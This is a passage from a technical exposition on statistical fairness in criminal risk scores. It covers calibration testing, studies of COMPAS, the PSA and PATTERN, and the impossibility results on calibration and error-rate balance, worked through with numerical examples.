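A regression can detect smaller gaps because it combines the evidence from every score. In the logistic version of Cleary's test, b₂ is again the coefficient on group membership and b₃ the coefficient on its product with the score. If b₃ is zero and b₂ is negative, members of the group with G = 1 reoffend less often than other people with the same score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to everyone else's. If b₃ is negative, each extra point on the score adds less to their risk than to other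 people's. With a sample the size of Broward County's, the test could detect a steady gap of roughly three percentage points. Gaps that favour one group at low scores and the other at high scores are harder to detect, especially if the researcher leaves out b₃.

When scores are probabilities, few people share the same score, so researchers sort people into bins. Narrow bins give noisy recidivism rates. Wide bins mix people with different risks, which, like a cutoff, can make a group-calibrated score look miscalibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar warning about tools that report only "low", "medium" and "high".

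Isotonic regression, which uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, doesn't require choosing bins in advance. A researcher can fit one curve to each group and compare them. The fitted curve is not evidence of monotonic calibration, because the method never allows it to fall. The amount of merging the algorithm had to do is more useful evidence. If it merged two scores that each had thousands of people, risk probably does fall from the lower score to the higher one. If each score had only a handful of people, the dip may well be noise.

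### Why small groups look worse calibrated

Researchers often reduce the whole chart to one number, such as the average distance between the scores and the observed rates. Small groups tend to do badly on this measure even when their scores are accurate. Suppose everybody with a score of 0.5 has exactly a 50 per cent chance of reoffending. Among 1,000 such people, the observed reoffending rate will differ from 50 per cent by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Among 10, it will differ by about 12 points. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel when the researcher averages over all the scores, because a distance is never negative.

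Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that this can lead an analyst to conclude that a model is less well calibrated for a minority when only the group sizes differ. They combine two existing remedies. One is to search for the largest number of bins for which the observed rate still rises from bin to bin, with at least 10 people in each. The other is to subtract the error that chance alone would produce. If a bin has n people, an average score of s and an observed rate of p, its corrected squared error is

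(p − s)² − p(1 − p) / (n − 1).

The measure is the square root of the average of these values, with each bin weighted by its number of people.

Petersen and colleagues tested the combined measure on artificial data in which they knew the true risks. The risk equalled the score in one case and the square of the score in the other, where a score of 0.5 meant a risk of 25 per cent. They repeated each experiment 100 times at several sample sizes. The usual measures, with a fixed 15 bins, were badly inflated in small samples, especially when the scores were perfectly calibrated. The combined measure did better than all the alternatives they tried.

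It has two limitations here. The search for bins assumes that the curve rises, so the measure cannot test monotonic calibration. It also measures the distance between rates and scores, which makes sense only if the scores are probabilities. For COMPAS deciles, a researcher could apply the same correction to the gap between two groups:

(p_A − p_B)² − p_A(1 − p_A) / (n_A − 1) − p_B(1 − p_B) / (n_B − 1).

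If 6 of 10 people in group A and 80 of 200 in group B reoffend, the observed gap is 20 percentage points. The corrected squared gap is 0.012, which corresponds to a gap of about 11 points, so nearly half of the observed gap would be expected from group A's small size.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, but a small group's estimate can still be far off. Petersen and colleagues show this with records of 4,652 young people in Catalonia who had completed an educational programme after a conviction, 34 per cent of whom reoffended within five years. They trained a model on most of the records and tested it on a fifth of them, in 41 overlapping groups defined by sex, age, area of origin and province. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 200 random samples from each group's records, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the results varied. Every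 group had at least 100 people, but the intervals for small groups were so wide that they thought it nearly impossible to say whether the model was fair. They tested a research model, so the results are not evidence about any tool that Catalan courts use.

Some small groups really are less well calibrated. In a second study, on depression, Petersen and colleagues tested on about 160,000 people and left out any group with fewer than 2,000, but the groups with poorer calibration still tended to be small. A model has fewer examples to learn from in a small group, and they suggest that collecting more and better data will often help more than adjusting the algorithm. They also recommend publishing each group's result with its own interval, instead of a single verdict on whether the groups differ, so that experts in the field can decide how large a gap matters.

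### COMPAS in Broward County

Chouldechova compared rearrest rates at every COMPAS decile for the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's counts, with 95 per cent intervals. The score was approximately group-calibrated by race. Predictive parity also held when the high-risk label applied to scores above a cutoff of 4 or higher. Parity fails at very low cutoffs because nearly everybody has the high-risk label, so the share of labelled people who reoffend is close to the group's base rate, which was higher for Black defendants.

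Approximate calibration still allows a real difference between groups. Among defendants with a low label, the rearrest rate was six percentage points higher for Black defendants, and with more than 1,500 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the low label covers four scores. If Black defendants with that label more often had a 3 or a 4, their rate would be higher even under exact group calibration. The bar chart avoids this problem by showing each score separately, but its intervals are wider.

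Sex makes a much clearer difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this gap of about two points held across the range of scores. A county that detained everyone with a score of at least 7 would therefore hold some women who were less risky than men it released. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite anecdotal evidence that some judges know this and mentally discount women's scores.

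The same result is weak evidence of monotonic calibration. A steady two-point difference between the sexes makes sense only if risk generally rises with the score for both. Within each race, risk also rises from the low label to the high one. Neither finding rules out a small dip in risk from one decile to the next.

Wang and colleagues also tried to check calibration in Broward County but gave up because the subgroups were too small. They started with 11,757 people but could calculate a PSA score for only 1,954, less than a third the size of Chouldechova's sample.

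### The Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky

Wang and colleagues had far more data from Kentucky, which had used the PSA since July 2013. Their data covered 250,778 people, of whom 81 per cent were white, 17 per cent were Black and 32 per cent were women. The outcome in the main analysis was a new charge within two years that led to a conviction. For people who went to prison, the two years began at release. Arnold Ventures, the PSA's developer, paid for part of the study.

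Wang and colleagues trained five kinds of model that are hard to interpret, including random forests and boosted decision trees, and four that people can inspect. They then tested three scores for calibration by race and sex:

- The raw PSA total for new criminal activity, from 0 to 13.
- An explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a defendant, plus a few from pairs of facts. A judge could look up each contribution on a graph.
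- RiskSLIM, a method that produces a short table of whole-number points and converts the total to a probability.

RiskSLIM's table for Kentucky gives a defendant one point for having at least two prior arrests that led to a conviction, another for at least three, and another for at least five. The probability of reoffending is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points)), so totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 mean 12, 27, 50 and 73 per cent. It is easy for a score with four values to be monotonic. Its success on group calibration is more impressive, because with so many people at each score, random variation could hardly have obscured a sizeable gap in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants.

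The EBM and RiskSLIM met both conditions for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The raw PSA total approximately met both for scores below 10 but met neither at higher scores. Few defendants had totals of 12 or 13, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this made the rates at the highest scores erratic.

The scaled PSA passed both tests in full. Its top score covers raw totals from 9 to 13, which merges the scores that had failed. Merging them either removed failures that were only noise or hid real ones. The scaled version also lost a little predictive accuracy, and Kentucky's judges were seeing the raw total instead.

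The AUCs were similar across the main groups:

| | Black | White | Other race | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, raw total | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.709 |
| EBM | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.712 |

RiskSLIM had the smallest gap in ranking accuracy between Black and white defendants, at 0.003, but the EBM ranked every group in the table more accurately. The small gap is therefore a poor reason to prefer RiskSLIM to the EBM. The EBM would also rank Black defendants more accurately than the PSA ranks white defendants.

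#### The "Other" group

All three scores failed for people whose race was neither Black nor white. At the same score, they reoffended much less often than Black and white defendants, so the scores overstated their risk. Wang and colleagues left this group out of their overall verdict and suggested that a lack of data might explain the failure, since the group made up only 2.49 per cent of the sample.

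That explanation is incomplete. The group had 6,240 people, slightly more than Chouldechova's whole Broward County sample. Noise in a group of that size might make the curve jagged, but it would not usually push it well below the others. A shortage of training examples could explain why the EBM and RiskSLIM did badly, but not why the PSA did, because its designers had developed it earlier on about 1.5 million cases from some 300 jurisdictions. The category may be part of the problem. It combines people recorded as Asian, Indian and "Other", and the combined curve does not show whether the PSA overstates risk for all of them.

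#### Violent reoffending

The results were less consistent for violent offences, which only 3.4 per cent of people committed within two years by the study's definition. The PSA has a separate total for these offences, from 0 to 7. The observed rate rose with the total up to 6 but was zero at 7, where there were probably very few people. If ten people had a total of 7 and each had a 15 per cent risk, there would be about a 20 per cent chance that none of them committed a violent offence.

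The EBM had the highest overall AUC of the three scores, but it failed both conditions for violent offences, with irregular curves for every group. RiskSLIM's curves rose with the score and roughly overlapped across groups. A developer who chose a model by AUC would therefore have picked the one with the worst calibration.

Wang and colleagues judged these curves by eye. Among defendants with the same violence total on the PSA, the rate was consistently higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and for men than for women. They considered the curves close enough to satisfy group calibration, but in a sample of 250,000, a regression test might well have found the same gaps statistically significant. Whether the tool passes depends partly on how large a gap one is willing to ignore, and Wang and colleagues did not set a limit in advance.

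The Kentucky results may not hold elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained models on data from either Kentucky or Broward County and tested them on data from the other. For the models that are hard to interpret, the AUC for general reoffending fell by 0.035 to 0.060 in Broward County and by 0.051 to 0.086 in Kentucky. The reoffending rate also peaked at different ages, between 18 and 29 in Broward County and in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. A tool that gives extra points to the youngest defendants, as the PSA does to those under 23, could therefore order defendants by risk less accurately in one place than in the other.

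### Two federal tools

The federal courts assess people under supervision with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Chouldechova reported in 2017 that initial studies had found it group-calibrated by race but not by sex, the same pattern as COMPAS in Broward County. Those findings are nearly ten years old and may not apply to later versions.

More recent evidence covers PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), the tool used in federal prisons. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to revalidate it every year, including for racial and ethnic neutrality. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested version 1.3 on 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' web page of official reports, *AG Reports on FSA*,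 lists no newer revalidation.

PATTERN has separate points tables for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. General reoffending means a return to federal custody, or any rearrest except for a minor traffic offence, within three years. Points totals put each prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Prisoners without a disqualifying offence can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15 days, or about two months more credit for each year of programmes.

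The National Institute of Justice found that the general tools overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people of both sexes relative to white people. At the same score, in other words, white people were more likely to reoffend. The published averages make the problem visible without any regression:

| | Average general score at last assessment | Medium or high on the general tool | Reoffended within three years |
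|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 29.8 | 38.0% | 43.2% |
| Black men | 42.8 | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| Hispanic men | 33.7 | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Asian men | 22.9 | 26.0% | 27.7% |
| Native American men | 45.6 | 65.3% | 72.4% |
| White women | 20.3 | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| Black women | 20.5 | 21.0% | 26.6% |
| Hispanic women | 19.5 | 15.0% | 28.2% |

Black and white women had almost the same average score, and similar shares of them were at each risk level, but 26.6 per cent of the 1,237 Black women reoffended, compared with 34.2 per cent of the 2,112 white women. If equal scores meant equal risks, these rates should have been about the same. With samples this large, a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

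A similar comparison suggests that the tool understates the risk of Native American men relative to Black men. Native American men scored about 3 points higher on average. According to the National Institute of Justice's regressions, each extra point raises a man's odds of reoffending within three years by 5 or 6 per cent, so 3 points should raise a 50 per cent risk to about 54 per cent. But the observed rate among Native American men was 72 per cent.

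PATTERN nevertheless ranks people well within each group. For general reoffending over three years, the AUC was 0.80 among white men, 0.77 among Hispanic men, 0.75 among Black men and 0.73 among Native American men. The limited evidence on monotonic calibration is also favourable. Reoffending rates differed clearly between the four risk levels. Among men whose general risk level fell during their sentence, 35.5 per cent reoffended, compared with 47.4 per cent of those whose level stayed the same and 64.8 per cent of those whose level rose. These comparisons use broad categories, so they could miss a dip in the reoffending rate from one score to the next.

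The overprediction existed in earlier versions of PATTERN, and version 1.3 neither worsened nor fixed it. In April 2022, the attorney general changed the cutoffs between the general risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact. New cutoffs can move people into lower levels, but they don't change the scores, so a Black woman and a white woman with the same score still have different chances of reoffending.

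In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced another approach, a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction instead of rearrest. The National Institute of Justice thinks this could reduce some of the difference between groups, since arrests are a flawed measure of crime, but it did not know when the reconviction data would be ready. Wang and colleagues' results from Kentucky, where the outcome was a conviction, are some reason to think the change could help, although the PSA differs from PATTERN in many other ways.

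### Indigenous prisoners in Canada

An agency may keep using a tool on a small group even though nobody has properly tested it on that group, which raises a legal question as well as a statistical one. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the federal prison service's use of five psychological and actuarial tools, some of which estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown the tools to be valid for Indigenous people.

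The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the prison service had broken the law. A statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased, but it kept using them without investigating whether they were. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not decide whether the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. It held that the service had to at least research whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous people and, depending on the results, might have to change them or stop using them.

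## The conflict with equal average scores and equal error rates

Even if a prison service did the research that the Canadian court required and found its scores accurate for every group, people in one group who never reoffend could have higher average scores than people in another group who never reoffend. Kleinberg et al. and Chouldechova proved that some gap of this kind is almost unavoidable when base rates differ. Their proofs have different premises, and neither premise is group calibration.

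### Why the average scores cannot match

Kleinberg and colleagues consider scores that are well-calibrated within groups and balanced for the positive and negative classes. Balance means that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and so do non-reoffenders. Without balance for the negative class, non-reoffenders in one group get higher average scores although they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction.

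The proof takes two steps. Consider a group of N people, μ of whom reoffend. If ten of them score 0.3, well-calibration means that three of the ten reoffend, and their scores also add up to three. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to μ. Now let x be the average score of the N − μ people who do not reoffend and y the average score of the μ people who do. Adding up the scores this way must give the same total:

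(N − μ)x + μy = μ.

For each group, this is the equation of a straight line. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. Every such line passes through x = 0, y = 1, and its slope depends only on the base rate. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at that point, where the average score is 0 among non-reoffenders and 1 among reoffenders. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every non-reoffender must then score 0 and every reoffender 1, which is perfect prediction.

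In the two-group table, with the scores rewritten as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the line for group A is 48x + 52y = 52 and the line for group B is 52x + 48y = 48. The averages are:

| | Non-reoffenders (x) | Reoffenders (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.417 | 0.615 |
| Group B | 0.385 | 0.583 |

Both of A's averages are about 0.03 higher, even though the base rates differ by only four points. A larger difference in base rates widens the gaps. For a score that is well-calibrated within a group with base rate π, x is the average squared error divided by 1 − π, and 1 − y is that error divided by π. If the base rates were 51 and 39 per cent, as in Broward County, and the error were 0.20 in both groups, the gap would be 0.08 among non-reoffenders and 0.12 among reoffenders.

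The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, formulas that use race, and rules that involve chance. Equal base rates make balance possible but do not guarantee it. If half of each group reoffends, a toolmaker could give everyone in one group a score of 0.5, and in the other group give half the people 0.2 and half 0.8. Both sets of scores can be well-calibrated, but non-reoffenders would average 0.5 in the first group and 0.32 in the second.

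Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the result, in which nearly meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. How much this matters depends on what counts as "nearly". Someone who accepts a gap of 0.03 would find no conflict in the two-group table.

The proof uses well-calibration only to show that each group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders. Group calibration doesn't guarantee this. With the original scores of 1 to 4, group A's scores add up to 260, although only 52 of its members reoffend. The proof therefore doesn't apply to such scores, and showing whether a conflict remains requires other theorems.

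*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives the Kleinberg result as part of a more general argument that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Its introduction describes that result as a conflict between calibration and equal error rates. This is a common shorthand, but the theorem's balance conditions concern average scores. Suppose the non-reoffenders in one group all score 0.5, while half of those in another group score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The averages match, but a cutoff of 0.6 gives false positive rates of 0 and 50 per cent.

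### Matching one average at a time

Pleiss and colleagues asked what a toolmaker can keep if the score has to stay well-calibrated within groups. They plotted x, which they call the generalised false positive rate, against 1 − y, the generalised false negative rate. The possible scores for a group with base rate π then lie on the line

1 − y = ((1 − π) / π) x.

One end of the line is the origin, where prediction is perfect. At the other end, everyone in the group gets the base rate as their score. As a score becomes more accurate, it moves toward the origin and both error rates fall. Two groups with different base rates have lines that meet only at the origin, so both error rates can be equal across the groups only if prediction is perfect. With imperfect prediction, a toolmaker can still equalize either one of the two rates.

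If nobody can improve the score for the group with the larger error, the toolmaker has to make the other group's score worse to equalize the errors. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking some members of that other group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because people picked at random reoffend at the base rate on average.

In the two-group table, raising B's average score among non-reoffenders from 0.385 to A's 0.417 means replacing the scores of about a third of B, chosen at random, with 0.48. The gap between the groups' average scores among reoffenders then widens from 0.03 to 0.07. Nobody in A benefits, and someone in B with a 20 per cent risk may be given a score of 0.48 at random. Pleiss and colleagues raise both objections to their own method. A toolmaker could avoid the randomness by using a coarser formula for B, but B's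 errors would have to rise by the same amount, because only one point on B's line has the required average among non-reoffenders.

The method was tested on three datasets. In predicting income, equalising the false negative rates of men and women widened the gap between their false positive rates. In predicting heart disease, a missed case was weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm. The weighted error rates of middle-aged and older adults were already nearly equal, so the method changed little.

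On the COMPAS data, it was impossible to equalise false positives while keeping the scores well calibrated. If each race's own rearrest rates serve as the scores for the low and high labels, ProPublica's counts give black defendants who were not rearrested an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.36 for their white counterparts. Even the worst well-calibrated score for white defendants, which gives everyone their base rate of 0.39, falls short of 0.48. Equalising the average scores of people who were rearrested fails for the same reason.

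Pleiss and colleagues conclude that calibration was incompatible with any error-rate constraint in this case, which is slightly too strong for ProPublica's counts. Replacing the scores of 13 per cent of white defendants with 0.39 would equalise the sum of the two generalised error rates, although a court would need a reason to care about that sum. Calibrated scores cannot equalise two different combinations of the errors at once unless prediction is perfect. For COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues prefer to improve prediction for Black defendants by collecting more data or finding more informative facts.

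### An exact account of the trade-off

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, published in January 2026, Elzayn and Goldin replace the all-or-nothing theorem with an equation. They assume only that the score is well-calibrated overall, so it may be wrong for each group. For two groups A and B, the equation is

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of non-reoffenders).

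Miscalibration is a weighted sum, over all scores, of the difference between A's and B's reoffending rates at each score. Imbalance is a weighted sum of the difference between A's and B's average scores among reoffenders and the same difference among non-reoffenders. Each weight is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is A's share of those people. A difference therefore counts for more when more people have that score or outcome, and when A and B are closer to equal in number among them.

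The two-group table can be used to check this. The score is group-calibrated, so miscalibration is zero. Reoffenders are half the population and 52 per cent of them belong to A, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.1248. Multiplying this by the gap of 0.032 gives 0.004. Non-reoffenders contribute another 0.004, for a total of 0.008. On the other side, the mean squared error is 0.20 and A's share differs between reoffenders and non-reoffenders by 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, so the product is also 0.008.

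The proof splits the covariance between group and outcome, which measures how strongly they go together. Let G be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. Because the score is well-calibrated overall,

Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(S, G).

Splitting Cov(S, G) by outcome gives

Cov(S, G) = imbalance + D × Cov(Y, G),

where D is the average score of all reoffenders minus that of all non-reoffenders. Putting the two together,

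miscalibration + imbalance = (1 − D) × Cov(Y, G).

In the table, Cov(Y, G) is 0.01 and D is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so (1 − D) × Cov(Y, G) is again 0.008. A perfect score would have D = 1, which would make this product zero. If a score is well-calibrated overall, its mean squared error equals (1 − D) times the variance of Y, which gives the form with the mean squared error.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side of their equation the "total unfairness budget". If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero everywhere, either the error is zero or the base rates are equal, which is the Kleinberg theorem. The equation can also be used to measure the unfairness of compromises. Giving everyone in the two-group table a score of 0.5 removes the imbalance but creates miscalibration of 0.010, raising the total because the score is less accurate. Randomly replacing a third of B's scores raises the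 total to 0.0083, all of it among reoffenders.

When a score is more accurate, the gaps between groups add up to a smaller total. That is a good argument for better prediction, but the total is a net figure, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. The total can be zero even when the score is seriously unfair to both groups.

The signs also show that calibration and balance do not always conflict. The federal prison tool PATTERN overpredicts risk for Black men relative to white men, even though Black men have the higher base rate. Converting its scores to probabilities using the pooled reoffending rates would make miscalibration negative for Black men, so the imbalance would have to be larger than the budget. Recalibrating by race would then reduce both miscalibration and imbalance.

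Elzayn and Goldin ran two experiments on the COMPAS data. They trained their own models to predict two-year recidivism without using race, instead of testing Northpointe's scores. In one experiment, they trained four kinds of model on more and more facts about each defendant and recalibrated the results. The measured total closely followed the equation, and it fell as the models became more accurate. Since the equation is a theorem, the match mainly confirms that recalibration works well enough on a dataset of this size.

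The other experiment is more informative because no theorem determines how fairness methods behave in practice. Methods from two popular software libraries tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and they often reduced accuracy, which raised total unfairness. As the penalty on imbalance in a logistic regression increased, the model's calibration steadily worsened. When the penalty applied only to the imbalance among reoffenders, the imbalance among non-reoffenders eventually reversed direction.

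All of this assumes a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10 per cent of people in the lower half and 90 per cent in the upper half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The score is then well-calibrated within groups and perfectly balanced at every outcome, although the groups' averages differ and the predictions are imperfect. A tool that predicted the seriousness of reoffending might therefore avoid the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the conflict still arises if one group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average score never changes faster than the outcome does. Their example doesn't meet the second condition, because the score jumps by 0.5 at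 the midpoint.

### Why the error rates cannot match at a cutoff

Chouldechova's result is the one that fits the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, which was about labels. It concerns four numbers for each group: the base rate p, the false positive rate FPR, the false negative rate FNR, and the positive predictive value PPV, which is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in each group.

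Counting people gives the connection. In a group of n people, np reoffend, and np(1 − FNR) of them have the high-risk label. These are a fraction PPV of everyone with the label, so the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk is np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the n(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a label had a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 35 per cent for both Black and white defendants in Broward County. Black defendants, with a base rate of 51 per cent, would have a false positive rate of 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 45 per cent. White defendants, with a base rate of 39 per cent, would have a rate of 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 28 per cent. The actual gap in false positive rates was larger because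 COMPAS also had a lower FNR for Black defendants.

The result has a different exception from the Kleinberg theorem's. If everyone labelled high-risk reoffends, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. A label applied to exactly half of the reoffenders in each group and to nobody else would satisfy predictive parity and have equal error rates, although it would be far from a perfect predictor. Requiring parity for the low-risk label as well would rule out such a label.

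The premise is predictive parity at a particular cutoff, which a group-calibrated score may not have, as the two-group table showed. The identity still holds for each group, as it does for any label, but without equal PPVs it no longer implies that the error rates differ. Reich and Vijaykumar use this to reconcile calibrated scores with equal error rates in the resulting decisions. Group calibration does lead to the conflict when the score has only two values, because it then amounts to predictive parity for both labels.

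Chouldechova explains that a toolmaker who keeps predictive parity and equalises the false positive rates must let the false negative rates differ. In Broward County, with the PPV for Black defendants set at the white level of 59 per cent, this would raise Black defendants' false negative rate from 28 to about 70 per cent. The toolmaker could instead equalise the false negative rates and let the false positive rates differ, but that moves the disparity from reoffenders to people who do not reoffend.

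Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to drop predictive parity, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants in ProPublica's counts, 70 per cent of Black defendants labelled high-risk would be rearrested, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants with that label. The label would then understate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. Even a smaller gap between these percentages would allow many more combinations of error rates than exact parity does.

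Making one group worse off can also equalize false positive rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. Lowering the cutoff to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, matching the other group's. More people in that group who would not reoffend are labelled high risk, while no one in the other group loses the label.

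### Do unequal error rates show unequal treatment?

Suppose that the scores in the two-group table are everyone's true risks, and that a court detains anyone with a risk of at least 50 per cent. The false positive rate is then 39.6 per cent in group A (19 of 48) and 21.2 per cent in group B (11 of 52). This is nearly the twofold gap that ProPublica found, even though the scores contain no errors and the court applies the same standard to both groups. The gap arises because group A has more people with a 60 per cent risk, 40 per cent of whom do not reoffend.

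To find out whether a court holds two groups to the same standard, we need to look at the people at the margin, whose risk is just high enough for detention. Error rates also average over people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is distributed in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a group may have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or because it has a higher base rate, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

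Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model to predict rearrest for violent crime among 3,377 defendants in Broward County, then chose a single threshold that would detain 30 per cent of them. Among defendants who were not rearrested for violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. They also show that equal base rates would not generally remove this gap, because two groups can have the same average risk, but the one with more people at the high end will usually have more false positives.

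Equalising the error rates requires a different threshold for each group. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants in the Broward data were rearrested for violent offences. If the best single threshold is a 25 per cent risk, the best way to equalise false positive rates is to detain white defendants from a risk of 17 per cent and Black defendants from 31 per cent. (One sentence in their text swaps the two thresholds, but the discussion after it makes sense only in this order.) A white defendant with a 20 per cent risk would then be detained, while a Black defendant with a 30 per cent risk would be released.

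Equal false positive rates could hurt both groups. White defendants would face too strict a standard, and if most victims of violent crime come from the offender's own community, Black communities would suffer more of the crimes that detention would have prevented. In the 2017 analysis, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalizing these rates would lead to 7 per cent more violent crime by released defendants, with the same number of people in jail. The single threshold would release about 14 per cent of the people detained under this policy. In an expanded 2023 version of their paper with three co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that formal fairness constraints typically lead to policies that are worse than some alternative on every goal.

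False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors bringing minor drug cases against many low-risk Black people, who are then released before trial. If ProPublica's counts included 1,000 more such people with low scores and no later arrest, the false positive rate for Black defendants would drop from 45 to 29 per cent (805 of 2,795), although the same 805 people would still be wrongly labelled. Discarding information can have the same effect. In the Broward data, blurring the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants eventually equalised the false positive rates, but by then the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57.

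These are strong reasons not to use equal error rates as a target or as proof of discrimination. They don't show that the gap is harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled low-risk a penalty of t_min and everyone labelled high-risk a penalty of t_max. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants exceeds that for white defendants by

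(t_max − t_min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

If the high-risk label added 12 months in jail, ProPublica's error rates would mean that Black defendants who were not rearrested spent an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants who were not rearrested. Among those who were rearrested, Black defendants would have spent an average of 2.4 months longer, because COMPAS labeled a smaller share of the white defendants in that group high-risk.

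Chouldechova found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among people with few prior offences, including those charged only with misdemeanours. Among all defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, priors and the seriousness of the charge. This adjustment has the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in ProPublica's similar model, so it is poor evidence that the formula is biased. It is better evidence that Black defendants face a higher false positive rate even when they have clean records.

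The two sides compare different people. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare defendants with the same risk, which is all a judge can know when deciding. Chouldechova compares people who went on to behave in the same way, which matters to someone who lost a year in jail and would have committed no crime. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* links this second comparison to due process, since a false positive in a detention decision means holding someone who would not have offended. In Broward County, a judge could have applied one standard to everyone and still have made more of the mistakes against Black defendants.

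A court can reduce that burden without setting a threshold for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data, raising the threshold for everyone, or making mistakes less harmful, for instance by replacing jail with community supervision. The last option reduces t_max − t_min in Chouldechova's formula. If the high-risk label added three months instead of 12, the difference between Black and white defendants who were not rearrested would fall from 2.6 months to less than three weeks, with the same scores and error rates.

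## Whether the conflict remains when scores are not probabilities

Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for probabilities, but many courts see deciles or points. Such a score can be group-calibrated and monotonically calibrated and still have the same average for reoffenders in each group, and the same average for non-reoffenders in each group, even though the base rates differ. Equalizing these averages does little for the people being scored, because relabeling a scale doesn't move anyone across a cutoff. Whether error rates must differ between groups depends on how many cutoffs have to give equal rates and on how each group is distributed across the scores.

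### Equal averages from a change of labels

If we replace the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the two-group table with 0, 23, 26 and 49, the same people still share a score and the order is the same. The score is therefore still group-calibrated and monotonically calibrated.

| Score | Reoffenders in A | Reoffenders in B | Non-reoffenders in A | Non-reoffenders in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
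| 23 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21 |
| 26 | 21 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| 49 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| People | 52 | 48 | 48 | 52 |
| Sum of their scores | 1,664 | 1,536 | 816 | 884 |
| Average score | 32 | 32 | 17 | 17 |

The scores of A's reoffenders sum to 6 × 23 + 21 × 26 + 20 × 49 = 1,664, so their average is 1,664 / 52 = 32. Reoffenders average 32 in both groups and non-reoffenders average 17 in both, although the base rates are 52 and 48 per cent. These figures come from an invented table, not a published result, but one example is enough to show that the two calibration conditions alone do not require the averages to differ between groups.

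The example works because an average score can be built up from error rates. Everyone has at least the lowest score, and each step up the scale adds the size of the step for everyone who reaches it. The average among non-reoffenders is therefore

s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)F₂ + (s₃ − s₂)F₃ + (s₄ − s₃)F₄,

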